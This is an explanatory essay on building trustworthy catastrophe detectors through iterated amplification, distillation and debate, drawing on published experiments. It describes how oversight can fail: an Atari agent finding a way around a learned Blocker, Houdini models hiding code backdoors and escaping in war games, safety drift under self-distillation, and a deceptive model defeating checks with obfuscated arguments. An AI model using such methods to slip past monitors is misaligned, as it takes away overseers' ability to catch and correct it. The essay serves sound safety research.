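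The form of the help strongly affected people's accuracy. Jain and colleagues tested nine displays on separate groups of people and compared their accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. Without help, individuals were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had judged wrongly. Search results and quotations raised the first figure to 79.3%, but the second rose only to 64.0%, which was not a significant change. Displays that added the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 84% to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than they were without help when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments avoided this over-reliance on the AI but didn't improve accuracy.

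If the same holds in the tree, a copy of A should send the line of code that treats a missing signal as zero up the tree, along with its verdict on whether the software is safe. But the benefit may not last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the display with the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

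The gain was also much smaller on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The model scored 68.9%, the human majority 49.9%, and the combination 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which items those were.

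Xu and colleagues then tested two kinds of help on the 191 items where the model was least confident. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%, but that lead is too small to mean much on a test set of 122 items. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy did not change significantly where the suggestions were wrong.

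The other kind of help is closer to amplification, although the human and the AI swap roles. The model divided the question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to the person and then combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on fact-finding, but it did not change on any of the three sets of deception questions. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model's subtasks covered what each conversation was about but not whether a participant was being deceptive. The evidence is weak because each deception set contributed only about ten items, but detecting deception is the task that matters most for a detector. The result suggests that a team can answer every subquestion correctly and still fail because it chose the wrong subquestions.

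A larger study from October 2026 also found over-reliance. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included lies told by AI models and dangerous plans by AI agents. Committees of three unaided people scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. People's mistakes overlapped less with a model's than two different models' mistakes did with each other, which is a reason to keep a human in the team. But across 260 human-AI combinations, even the best rule for choosing between the human and AI answers scored 0.3 points lower on average than the better of the two alone.

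Help from an AI made people agree with it more, including when it was wrong. On items that Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time, while committees that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence, were right only 20.6%. Dividing the question into subtasks, with Google's Gemini as the assistant, led to a similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of working out their own. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also did better on the items that the models got right.

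The most worrying figures for a catastrophe detector concern detailed plans that would lead an AI agent to do something unsafe. Unaided committees missed 10.3% of these plans, while committees with candidate answers missed 18.8% and those with subtasks missed 15.1%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that the assistance caused the increase. They suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, and testing this on cases where the AI is confidently wrong.

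## Distilling the team's judgement and repeating the process

A team that needs 156 hours of work to judge one dam design is too slow to supervise training, though it can check an occasional output. H's part in judging a million of M's outputs would take about 333,000 hours at 20 minutes each, or some 167 years of full-time work. Distillation avoids this by training a single fast model to reproduce the team's verdicts.

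### The loop

Developers start with a trusted model, A₀, and repeat five steps, with n counting the rounds from zero:

1. Form the team Amp(H, Aₙ).
2. Give the team a large set of outputs to judge, together with the kinds of subquestion that such judgements raise, and record its answers.
3. Train a new model, Aₙ₊₁, to give the same answers without the team's help.
4. Check whether Aₙ₊₁ still deserves trust, and discard it if it does not.
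5. Replace the copies of Aₙ with copies of Aₙ₊₁ and return to step 1.

H stays the same throughout, and only the assistants improve. Step 2 includes subquestions because H will soon ask A₁ about sensors and reservoir depths as well as whole dam designs. If A₁ were trained only on whole designs, it might answer the subquestions poorly.

Without distillation, each round would multiply the number of questions by about 780. If the second team used whole teams as assistants instead of single models, each of the 780 assistants in the dam example would need its own tree of 781 questions, about 609,000 in total. A third round would bring the total to 475 million. With distillation, every round takes 781 questions, but each new model is an imperfect copy of the team it was trained to imitate.

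*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, reduces the loop to one repeated line of pseudocode, A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)). The loop has no separate check and instead requires the distillation method to be narrow and robust enough to introduce no new aims. It starts from a random model rather than a trusted one, but readers pointed out that this does no harm, because H can ignore useless assistants in the first round and answer alone.

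The same summary compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. A neural network suggests moves, and a search procedure uses the network many times to look ahead and choose better ones. The network then learns to predict the search's choices, which makes the next search stronger. AlphaGo Zero can also learn from who wins each game. Amp(H, A) has no such result against which to check its verdict on an unbuilt dam, so its only standard is how H divides questions and combines answers.

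### Imitating the team or earning its approval

Aₙ₊₁ can learn from the team in two ways. In imitation, developers train it to produce the same answer as the team. In training by reward, Aₙ₊₁ writes its own answer, the team scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Imitation limits Aₙ₊₁ to roughly the team's level, and it can also be needlessly hard. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but could not imitate one without pencil and paper. Training with reward lets Aₙ₊₁ find answers that the team could recognise as good but could not have written, but it also favours any answer that the team wrongly scores highly. A commenter on the summary thought the imitation version was safe and the reward version unsafe, and asked for separate names so that people would stop confusing them.

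For a detector that returns only a yes or a no, the two methods are nearly equivalent, since rewarding Aₙ₊₁ for agreeing with the team leads it towards the same verdicts as imitation. They differ more when Aₙ₊₁ also has to explain its verdicts. Suppose the team scores reports on the spillway software by how clear and convincing they are. A model trained to imitate the team will learn to write reports like the team's, but one trained to get high scores may learn to sound certain about a sensor it has not checked.

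### The first demonstration

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested whether the loop could learn anything without an outside score. They used puzzles with known answers so they could measure the results, but withheld those answers from X, the model they were training.

One puzzle is to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is applied repeatedly to 64 items. To find its position after 20 shuffles, H asks X where the item goes after ten, then where an item starting there goes after ten more. At first X's answers are random, but H can work out two or three shuffles without X by looking up the result of each single shuffle. Once X has learned to copy those answers, H can use them to handle four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

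Rather than finishing one round before starting the next, Christiano and colleagues ran four processes at the same time:

- H answered sample questions with X's help, and the researchers recorded each subquestion and final answer that H chose.
- A second model, H′, learned to predict those choices.
- H′ took H's place and answered many more questions with X's help.
- X learned to reproduce the answers that H′ and X had reached together.

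H′ saves labour because dividing a question is easier to learn than solving it. In a real detector, H′ would also be one more model to trust, since X would learn the person's judgement only from H′'s imitation of it.

The table gives the five puzzles and the number of times the researchers had to call on H for each.

| Puzzle | What X had to find | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffles | An item's position after up to 63 shuffles | 7,000 |
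| Linked definitions | The value of a variable defined through other variables | 6,000 |
| Connected groups | The label that belongs to a point's group | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | 24,000 |
| Pattern sums | The total of a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

X learned all five, and was at worst modestly slower than a model trained directly on the correct answers. It needed about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X had to work out each answer before X could learn it. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas the loop needed H at most 24,000 times. This low use of H is the most encouraging result for the scheme, because human time would be the scarcest resource for a detector's developers.

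X was always somewhat less accurate than the team it was copying. In the shuffling puzzle, accuracy also fell slightly at each deeper level, because each correct answer depended on several correct answers from the level below. The researchers made the puzzles larger whenever X reproduced at least 85% of its training answers. That threshold is reasonable for puzzles but would be very low for detecting catastrophes.

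H was a short program that always divided the puzzles correctly, not a person. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, said that using a human would have introduced complications and that it planned to do so later. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments did not show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn such messy divisions. The researchers also used only imitation, although they suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward. The puzzles gave X no reason to mislead anyone, so the experiments show that the loop can pass on competence but do not test whether it can pass on trustworthiness.

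### The induction and where it can fail

The case for trusting the later models is an argument by induction. If Aₙ is trusted, and the team Amp(H, Aₙ) is competent to judge Aₙ₊₁, then Aₙ₊₁ can be trusted. Since A₀ is trusted, so is A₁, then A₂, and so on.

The argument assumes that A₀ is trustworthy, but developers' evidence for this, such as its weakness or its record in tests, could be misleading. If A₀ subtly distorts its answers and nobody notices, A₁ learns from a team that relied on those answers, and each later model may inherit the fault. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, warns that a failure may persist across successive versions if attempts to correct it do not work.

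Even if A₀ is trustworthy, the team must be able to judge the new *model*, which is harder than judging the outputs it produces in testing. A team could correctly judge ten thousand of A₁'s answers and still not know what A₁ would do in a situation outside that sample. ARC faces the same difficulty in judging M. The check in step 4 therefore needs the same methods for exposing rare bad behaviour that developers hope to use on M, although the model checked in each round is weaker than M and probably easier to check.

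Copying can also lose the skill the detector needs. Suppose one training example in ten thousand involves a particular kind of catastrophe, and A₁ always misses that kind but otherwise agrees with the team. A₁ then agrees with the team 99.99% of the time, yet M could cause that kind of catastrophe without triggering the detector. Christiano required the amplified team to be at least as good as its assistant in every situation, and distillation would have to meet a similar standard for the loop to be useful here. Training for average agreement does not guarantee that, so developers would have to add many examples of rare kinds of catastrophe, and they can do this only for the kinds they have thought of.

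The risks accumulate over the rounds, as a filter's misses do over repeated attempts. If each round independently has a 99% chance of preserving trust, the chance that trust survives ten rounds is only about 90%.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) gives a reason to take the copying problem seriously. In its experiment, a model was trained to answer as it would if it saw a short extra remark, such as "Excellent", when the remark was absent. The updated model then became the teacher for the next update. The training questions were twenty harmful requests, all of which the model at first refused or answered safely.

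The remark alone did not make the models more willing to help with harmful requests, but repeated training did. Microsoft's Phi-4 went from complying with 26% of 440 other unsafe requests to complying with 94%, and Alibaba's Qwen3 went from 31% to 97%. The change was greater in larger models. The models' performance on mathematics and following instructions stayed intact, so ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed the change.

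These figures are for the more damaging of two training methods, measured at the stage of training where the models behaved worst. Neither a remark telling the model not to help nor training on randomly chosen harmless questions caused the drift, but training on harmless questions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected did. The experiment also had no person or team to correct the teacher, so it is an analogy for amplification rather than a test of it. It still shows that a model can lose a safety property through many small updates, even if none contains an obviously bad example, so step 4 has to test for that property directly.

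### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's reply

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long criticism of the scheme, and Christiano answered it point by point. Yudkowsky's first objection was that a system made of good parts is not necessarily good. He imagined training kind and moral people to carry out the individual steps of a computer program. If none of them knows what the program is for, their morality does not affect what it does. Letting them depart from the instructions would not help, because they would not know when to do so.

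Yudkowsky thought an amplified team would end up in the same position. Suppose each member works for one day and can learn algebra in that time, but the team has to invent a method for training neural networks that depends on advanced calculus. He could see no way for the team to succeed unless its members ran a powerful program that none of them understood. The team would then have an ability that its members lacked, and nothing would ensure that it also had their good intentions.

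Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, processes that search for whatever scores well by some measure, rather than appearing by itself. His plan was to build weak agents that contain no harmful search, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing such a search, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning members could still carry out a harmful search together, and that the scheme would then face the original problem again.

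A detector could run into this trouble even if every member were honest. Suppose H asks a thousand copies of A to explain whether the dam is safe, and other copies forward the explanation they find most convincing. This selection favours convincing explanations, including confident mistakes. Before relying on the team, its developers would have to examine how it chooses between answers as well as who its members are.

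Yudkowsky's second objection was that the safety of an inexact imitation depends on how it differs from the person it copies. He was excited by the idea of exact imitation, because an exact imitation of a good person would have all of that person's qualities and no hidden additional ones. A slightly less intelligent version of the same person would probably be safe too, but a copy that merely fooled people in conversation could differ in any way that people cannot detect. He also doubted that developers could train even a good imitation of a human without first building a learning system powerful enough to be dangerous.

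Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He hoped instead for imperfect copies that make plenty of mistakes but pursue no harmful aims. To get them, developers would need informed oversight, so that the team could tell what the new model was doing. They would also need a way to ensure reliable behaviour in rare situations. He wrote that if somebody convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. He added that most of these difficulties would also affect other approaches to alignment.

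Some ways of combining trusted models may well be safe, so Yudkowsky did not show that the induction must fail. But Christiano's reply makes the scheme depend on two other unsolved problems. The loop produces more capable judges, while most of the reason to trust them must come from the check in step 4.

### How large each step can be

One defence of the scheme is that nobody has to make an extremely powerful system trustworthy all at once, because each new model is only slightly more capable than the best trusted one. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 experiment, guessed Yudkowsky would respond that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful for building one with an IQ of 200, but that developers are unlikely to have the first one.

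Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the gap in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They set AI models against each other in four games. A *Guard* tried to detect or stop bad behaviour, and a *Houdini*, usually the more capable model, tried to get away with it. They measured the models' general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. In the Elo system, a player rated 400 points above its opponent is expected to win ten games for every one it loses.

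They then estimated the chance of success if a Guard oversaw a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability. These estimates allow for intermediate steps, where the Guard first oversees a slightly stronger model and that model then becomes the next Guard.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify a hidden enemy through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
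| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a malfunction that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is less impressive because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. All four figures are also extrapolations, because the models' ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377 and so no Guard in the experiments faced a Houdini 400 points stronger.

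Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to catastrophe detection. A Houdini had to alter a program so that it still passed its normal tests but gave a wrong answer to one chosen input, and a Guard then inspected the code with the comments removed. More capable Houdinis won more often, but only because they produced more working backdoors. They were no better at getting a working backdoor past the Guard. In the terms used earlier for a deceptive M, greater ability raised q, the rate of catastrophic actions, without lowering r, the chance of catching one.

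That is more encouraging for a detector than the 10% figure, but it may not hold for harder tasks. Engels and colleagues noted that the backdoors were often obvious to humans and that real attacks can spread over several files. The game's winning conditions also don't penalize false alarms, so a Guard that called every program suspicious would have won every time.

### Calculating the number of steps

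Engels and colleagues call a chain of overseers *nested scalable oversight*. The chain succeeds only if the Guard wins at every step. Adding steps makes each contest easier for the Guard, because the two models are closer in ability, but it also gives the chain more chances to fail.

In the simplest version of the calculation, one extra point of general ability adds one point of skill for Guards and Houdinis alike. Let s be the total gap in general ability, n the number of steps, and a the Guard's advantage in the game when both sides have equal general ability. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

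P = [1 + 10^((s/n − a)/400)]^(−n).

The term s/n is the size of one step. The expression in square brackets describes a single contest, and raising it to the power −n gives the chance of winning all n contests. The table applies the formula to a total gap of 500 points, for Guards with advantages of 200 and 600 points.

| Steps | 200-point advantage: each step | 200-point advantage: whole chain | 600-point advantage: each step | 600-point advantage: whole chain |
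|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 15.1% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 18.4% | 88.2% | 77.9% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 16.4% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| 5 | 64.0% | 10.7% | 94.7% | 76.1% |
| 10 | 70.3% | 3.0% | 96.0% | 66.2% |

With the smaller advantage, two steps are best, and the chain still fails more than four times in five. With the larger one, three steps are best, and the chain fails about one time in five. If the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, a single step is best, because the Guard will probably lose each extra contest. As the Guard's advantage grows very large, the best number of steps approaches s × ln(10)/400, or about 174 points per step.

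These results count against the hope that small enough steps will make the induction safe. In this model, a Guard with a 200-point advantage loses about 24% of its contests even against a Houdini of equal ability. Smaller steps cannot reduce that figure, so a long enough chain will almost certainly break. The overseer's advantage matters more than step size, and anything that makes judging easier than deceiving, such as extra time or the freedom to run experiments, should help more than adding rounds.

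The calculation may be too pessimistic about a real loop, because it treats each step as one contest. Developers would test Aₙ₊₁ on many inputs, and an overseer that caught only 10% of bad actions could expose an untrustworthy model after a few dozen bad actions, provided it raised few false alarms. But the calculation also assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If every Guard inherits the same blind spot, repeated tests will not find it.

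Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the rest. They also told models to play the deceiver, and a model made deceptive by training might behave differently. Later work has used their analysis but apparently hasn't tested a whole chain. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) cites it while studying deception in negotiations between AI models, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites it while proposing a different safeguard, which operates during deployment.

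### Training M itself or training a separate judge

Developers could use the loop in two ways. In the first, the loop produces M itself. Each round's model is both a better assistant and a better product than the last, and developers eventually release one of them. The puzzle-solving X of 2018 is an example. In the second, developers train M by the cheapest means and use the loop to build a separate detector, C. This division is an inference from how the experiments differ, but it changes what the loop has to achieve.

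If the loop produces M, developers choose how far each model advances beyond the last, so they can slow down when the team is struggling to judge. But a company that trains its model through slow teams of people and assistants may fall behind a competitor that trains on automatic rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal to an approach.

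A separate detector avoids that burden, because M can be trained as fast as anyone else's model. But developers no longer control the last and most important gap, the one between C and M. If M improves by 500 points while the loop improves C by 200, C falls 300 points further behind, however carefully developers managed each round. They would then have to delay M or deploy it with a judge they know is too weak. C does have the easier job, since it only has to recognise a dangerous dam, while M has to design a useful one. The arrangement makes most sense while the loop's models can judge M's work but can't yet do it themselves. Once they can, developers could use the trusted model instead of M.

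### A separate judge in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) built a small separate judge without amplification. They wanted an AI agent to learn to play Atari games by trial and error without ever causing a catastrophe. A person watched every frame and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training. In the notation of the loop, the Blocker is a distillation of H alone.

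No event in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers chose one event in each game to count as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was the agent moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was the agent losing a life on the first level. All three are easy to recognise just before they happen, so the person needed no skill at the game.

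After 4.5 hours of human oversight, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Pong, the same Blocker also worked on agents that were built differently, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This is useful evidence for the separate arrangement because it shows that a judge trained on one model's behaviour can sometimes restrain another model that was trained to misbehave.

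The first Blocker failed in Road Runner, where an agent can score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. This learned detector prevented the usual way of doing so, but after 16 million frames the agent had found a way around it by trial and error. It waited in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

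Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames among the 20,000 they had used for training. The retrained Blocker cut deaths from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, a fiftieth of the 0.005 rate for an agent with no oversight. Even at the lower rate, 16 million frames would still contain about 1,600 deaths. The improvement from relabelling also shows that a few wrong labels can matter a lot when a detector has to be nearly perfect.

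The human labour grew quickly as catastrophes became rarer. Saunders and colleagues estimated it by multiplying three numbers: the time a person needs for each observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the Blocker must learn from. For Pong, where the Blocker had to learn one very simple rule, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Starting with such an agent would have raised the labour to 110 days.

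A capable M would be an even worse source of examples. If it attempted a catastrophe once in a million outputs, the same calculation gives about three years of round-the-clock watching, even at 0.8 seconds per output. Developers of a real detector would therefore have to invent most of their catastrophic examples or search for them, as Christiano's 2016 proposal assumed. Amplification would let the overseer judge harder examples, but developers would still have to find or invent them, and each judgement would take far longer than a glance at a screen.

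### Whether anyone has run the whole loop

No one seems to have published an experiment in which people ran the repeated loop to build a catastrophe detector. A search of research papers posted since June 2025 found none, although it would have missed unpublished work inside companies. More broadly, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Iterated amplification belongs to this family of methods.

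*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* recommends matched comparisons to test whether oversight stays effective as a system changes. For this loop, researchers could test every team and every model from A₀ onwards on the same hidden set of planted catastrophes, and record how often each team or model catches each kind. If a team catches a kind that the next model misses, that would point to a fault in distillation. If a team misses a kind that its own assistant catches alone, the fault lies in amplification.

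## When no single part of the question reveals the danger

Iterated amplification relies on the *factored cognition hypothesis*, the assumption that many people or models who each see a small part of a problem can together reach a judgement that none of them could reach alone. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, state the hypothesis as a claim about arguments. They think it plausible that for much of what an AI model knows, there is an argument, possibly very long, in which a person could understand every step. The argument doesn't have to resemble the reasoning that led the model to its answer.

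A detector needs the hypothesis to hold for every kind of catastrophe M could choose, whereas an everyday assistant can be useful if it holds for most questions.

### Parts that pass and a whole that fails

A pump moves the required 50 litres of water a second, and the pipe bolted to it withstands the required pressure of 10 bar. But the pump turns 25 times a second, which is also the rate at which the pipe, fixed at both ends, naturally vibrates. Each turn of the pump pushes the pipe a little further in the direction it is already moving, and after a few weeks the pipe cracks. Both parts meet their specifications, which don't cover vibration because neither manufacturer knew what the other part would be.

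If H asks whether each part meets its specification, two copies of A will truthfully answer yes, and H will approve the plant. H could spot the problem by comparing the pump's speed with the pipe's natural frequency. But the copy examining the pipe also has data on its length, weight, alloy and price, and it has no reason to report the frequency unless H asks. H would ask only after suspecting vibration, and by then H would already have done most of the work of finding the fault.

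Engineers deal with this by keeping lists of how machines have failed before, and H could check every part against such a list. That works for vibration, a familiar cause of broken pipes. But a design by a system more capable than any engineer may fail in a way that no one has listed.

H could also ask about combinations directly, as in the random check of pairs described earlier, and would eventually reach the pump and the pipe. But suppose the pipe vibrates at the wrong frequency only when a certain bracket loosens in hot weather. H would then have to check sets of three components. A plant with a thousand components has about half a million pairs but 166 million sets of three, which would take about 28 million hours to check at ten minutes each. The number of parts involved in an honest mistake is a matter of luck, but a deceptive M can choose a number too large to check.

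### Experiments in judging piece by piece

Ought studied the hypothesis under the name *factored evaluation*, in which people judge a long argument by checking its steps separately. In 2021, OpenAI researchers cited Ought's 2020 report, *Evaluating arguments one step at a time*, when they wrote that nobody yet knew how far natural tasks could be broken down.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest early test on a real task. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised every passage, then summarised batches of those summaries, and continued until one summary of the whole book remained. People trained the model by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had just read, which at the higher levels was a set of other summaries,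 so they didn't need to read the whole book. This saved time, because reading and summarising a whole book took a person over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020 that it had not seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and scored the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, and some human summaries got the same scores. But on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. Errors from every level ended up in the final summary, so the model's summaries also scored significantly lower than its work on any of the component tasks, and the component scores alone would have made them look better than they were.

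Some errors came from losing the connections between parts of a book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues expected similar trouble with mystery novels, where the importance of an early detail becomes clear only later. They described a harder case in which small hints of love or resentment run through a whole book. Each hint is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the final summary misses the main theme.

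A detector faces this last problem when a danger is spread across many details of a design. Longer memory would solve only part of it. The GPT-3 models could take in 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, while current models can read a whole book, so a copy of A could now look back at the chapter and see that the hand was for a dance. But the copy would still have to decide which of a thousand unremarkable details to pass on.

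In a side experiment, Wu and colleagues compared two sets of summaries using 100 questions about books and films. For one set, the model was given the question at every step, so it could pick out relevant details. Those summaries contained a correct answer to 29 of the questions, against 10 for ordinary summaries. The sample was small and the researchers did the marking themselves, but the size of the gap suggests that decomposition works much better when the model is given the question at every step. Every copy of A can be given the question "Could this design cause a disaster?", but that gives far less guidance than "Does anything vibrate at 25 cycles a second?"

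The difficulty remains with newer language models. In the 2026 human-AI studies described earlier, dividing questions into subtasks did not help people recognise deception or dangerous agent plans.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Nobody noticed the cracked pipe because nobody asked the right question. A team can also fail after asking every question it needs, if one of thousands of answers is false and the team can't find it. Researchers discovered how serious this problem is while testing debate, a method related to amplification.

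*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In a recursive debate, one agent breaks its claim into subclaims and the other picks the one it thinks is false. They then argue about that subclaim in the same way, until they reach something the human can check. A dispute about a large piece of software might narrow to which version of a library is installed, which the human can check without reading the rest of the code.

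Writing out the whole argument is often infeasible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short in the form an AI uses but far too long to produce in a form a human can check. Recursive debate avoids this problem by examining a single path through the argument, which works only if the honest agent can tell which path leads to the error.

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in this way. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. In its simplest form, the method goes as follows:

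1. The debater wants to defend a false claim. She picks a related statement, S, that neither side knows to be true or false.
2. She argues that S is true, and that if S is true, so is her claim. Together, these two subclaims would prove the claim.
3. Since the claim is false, exactly one of the subclaims must be false. If S is true, the error is in the second, and if S is false, it is in the first. Nobody knows which, because nobody knows whether S is true.
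4. She defends each subclaim in the same way with a new statement. There are now four subclaims, and still only one is false.

After ten rounds of splitting each claim in two, there are 1,024 subclaims, and only one is false. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is wrong but know only that each subclaim has about a one in a thousand chance of being the false one.

The judge would hear the same objection if the argument were sound and the opponent were bluffing. Checking one step rarely shows the judge which is the case, because almost all the steps in an obfuscated argument are correct too. The obfuscated physics arguments did not look unusual either, since honest ones were also long and depended on many steps. Two honest arguments had already reached around 30 steps with less than half of each written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side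 with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, the unfactored number mentioned earlier. A quick test proves that it has smaller prime factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has none below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which, at every stage of the argument, could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof behind the quick test. In the physics debates, they could not find a similar way for the judge to spot the trick.

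Amplification has the same weakness. According to a reply to a commenter who asked about it, the equivalent is dividing the question into subquestions that the model cannot answer. Such a tree of subquestions can look just like a good one unless somebody unpacks it completely. M could cause this by supplying a safety argument along with its design, if the team divides the question the way M does.

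### Why checking a few steps is not enough

Suppose M's safety argument has 10,000 steps, and any false step is easy to recognise when checked. The table shows what an overseer gains by checking steps at random.

| False steps among 10,000 | Chance of finding one by checking 1 step | By checking 100 steps | Steps to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 10% | about 2,600 |
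| 100 | 1% | about 64% | about 290 |

If the overseer initially thinks the argument is as likely to be sound as to contain one false step, then checking a hundred steps and finding them all correct should raise its confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to only 50.3%. Spot checks work well on robust arguments, which can go wrong only through many errors. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is robust or small enough for a search to find a single flaw.

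A catch rate of 0.01% is far too low for a detector that filters M's outputs, but it is a hundred times higher than the one-in-a-million rate that an ARC researcher thought would be enough for testing M before deployment. The problem with using it for testing is false alarms, because long honest arguments contain mistakes too. If each honest argument has one harmless slip and the overseer flags any slip it finds, then checking one step gives a false alarm rate, f, of one in ten thousand. If a deceptive M acts catastrophically once in a million tests, the rate of true catches, q × r, is one in ten billion, so false alarms outnumber true catches a million to one. To avoid false alarms, the overseer would have to know which errors matter. That depends on how a step fits into the whole argument, and decomposition removes that context.

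### What it costs to refuse

Unlike a debate judge, a detector doesn't need to decide who is right, so it can flag every output whose safety argument it cannot verify. In the theory of debate, a method is *sound* if false claims cannot win and *complete* if true claims can. Barnes has written that she always saw obfuscation as a problem of completeness, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated.

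The drawback is that the judge ignores true claims along with false ones. Suppose M's design is safe, its safety argument needs all 10,000 steps to hold, and the overseer is 99.99% sure of each. If its doubts about the steps are independent, the overseer can be only about 37% sure of the conclusion. To be 99% sure, it would need to be 99.9999% sure of every step, and few people are that sure of any claim about a pump.

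Barnes and Christiano expected the loss to be large. Human experts are often right to be 90% confident in an answer, but they can much less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from having seen hundreds of similar cases. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument small or robust enough to verify this way. As with other conservative flagging, most refusals would be of new and complicated designs.

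### Prover-estimator debate

The main attempt to reduce this burden is *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a new form of debate, meant to let the honest side express the right amount of doubt about where the flaw might be without having to find it.

One AI, the *prover*, gives an answer and defends it. The other, the *estimator*, states how likely it thinks the answer is to be true. The debate then repeats these steps for a fixed number of rounds:

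1. The prover breaks the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim.

In each round, the prover gains reward if the estimator's new probabilities conflict with its previous one in the direction the prover predicted, and loses reward if they conflict in the other direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also earns a reward at the start that depends on how far the estimator agrees with the prover's answer.

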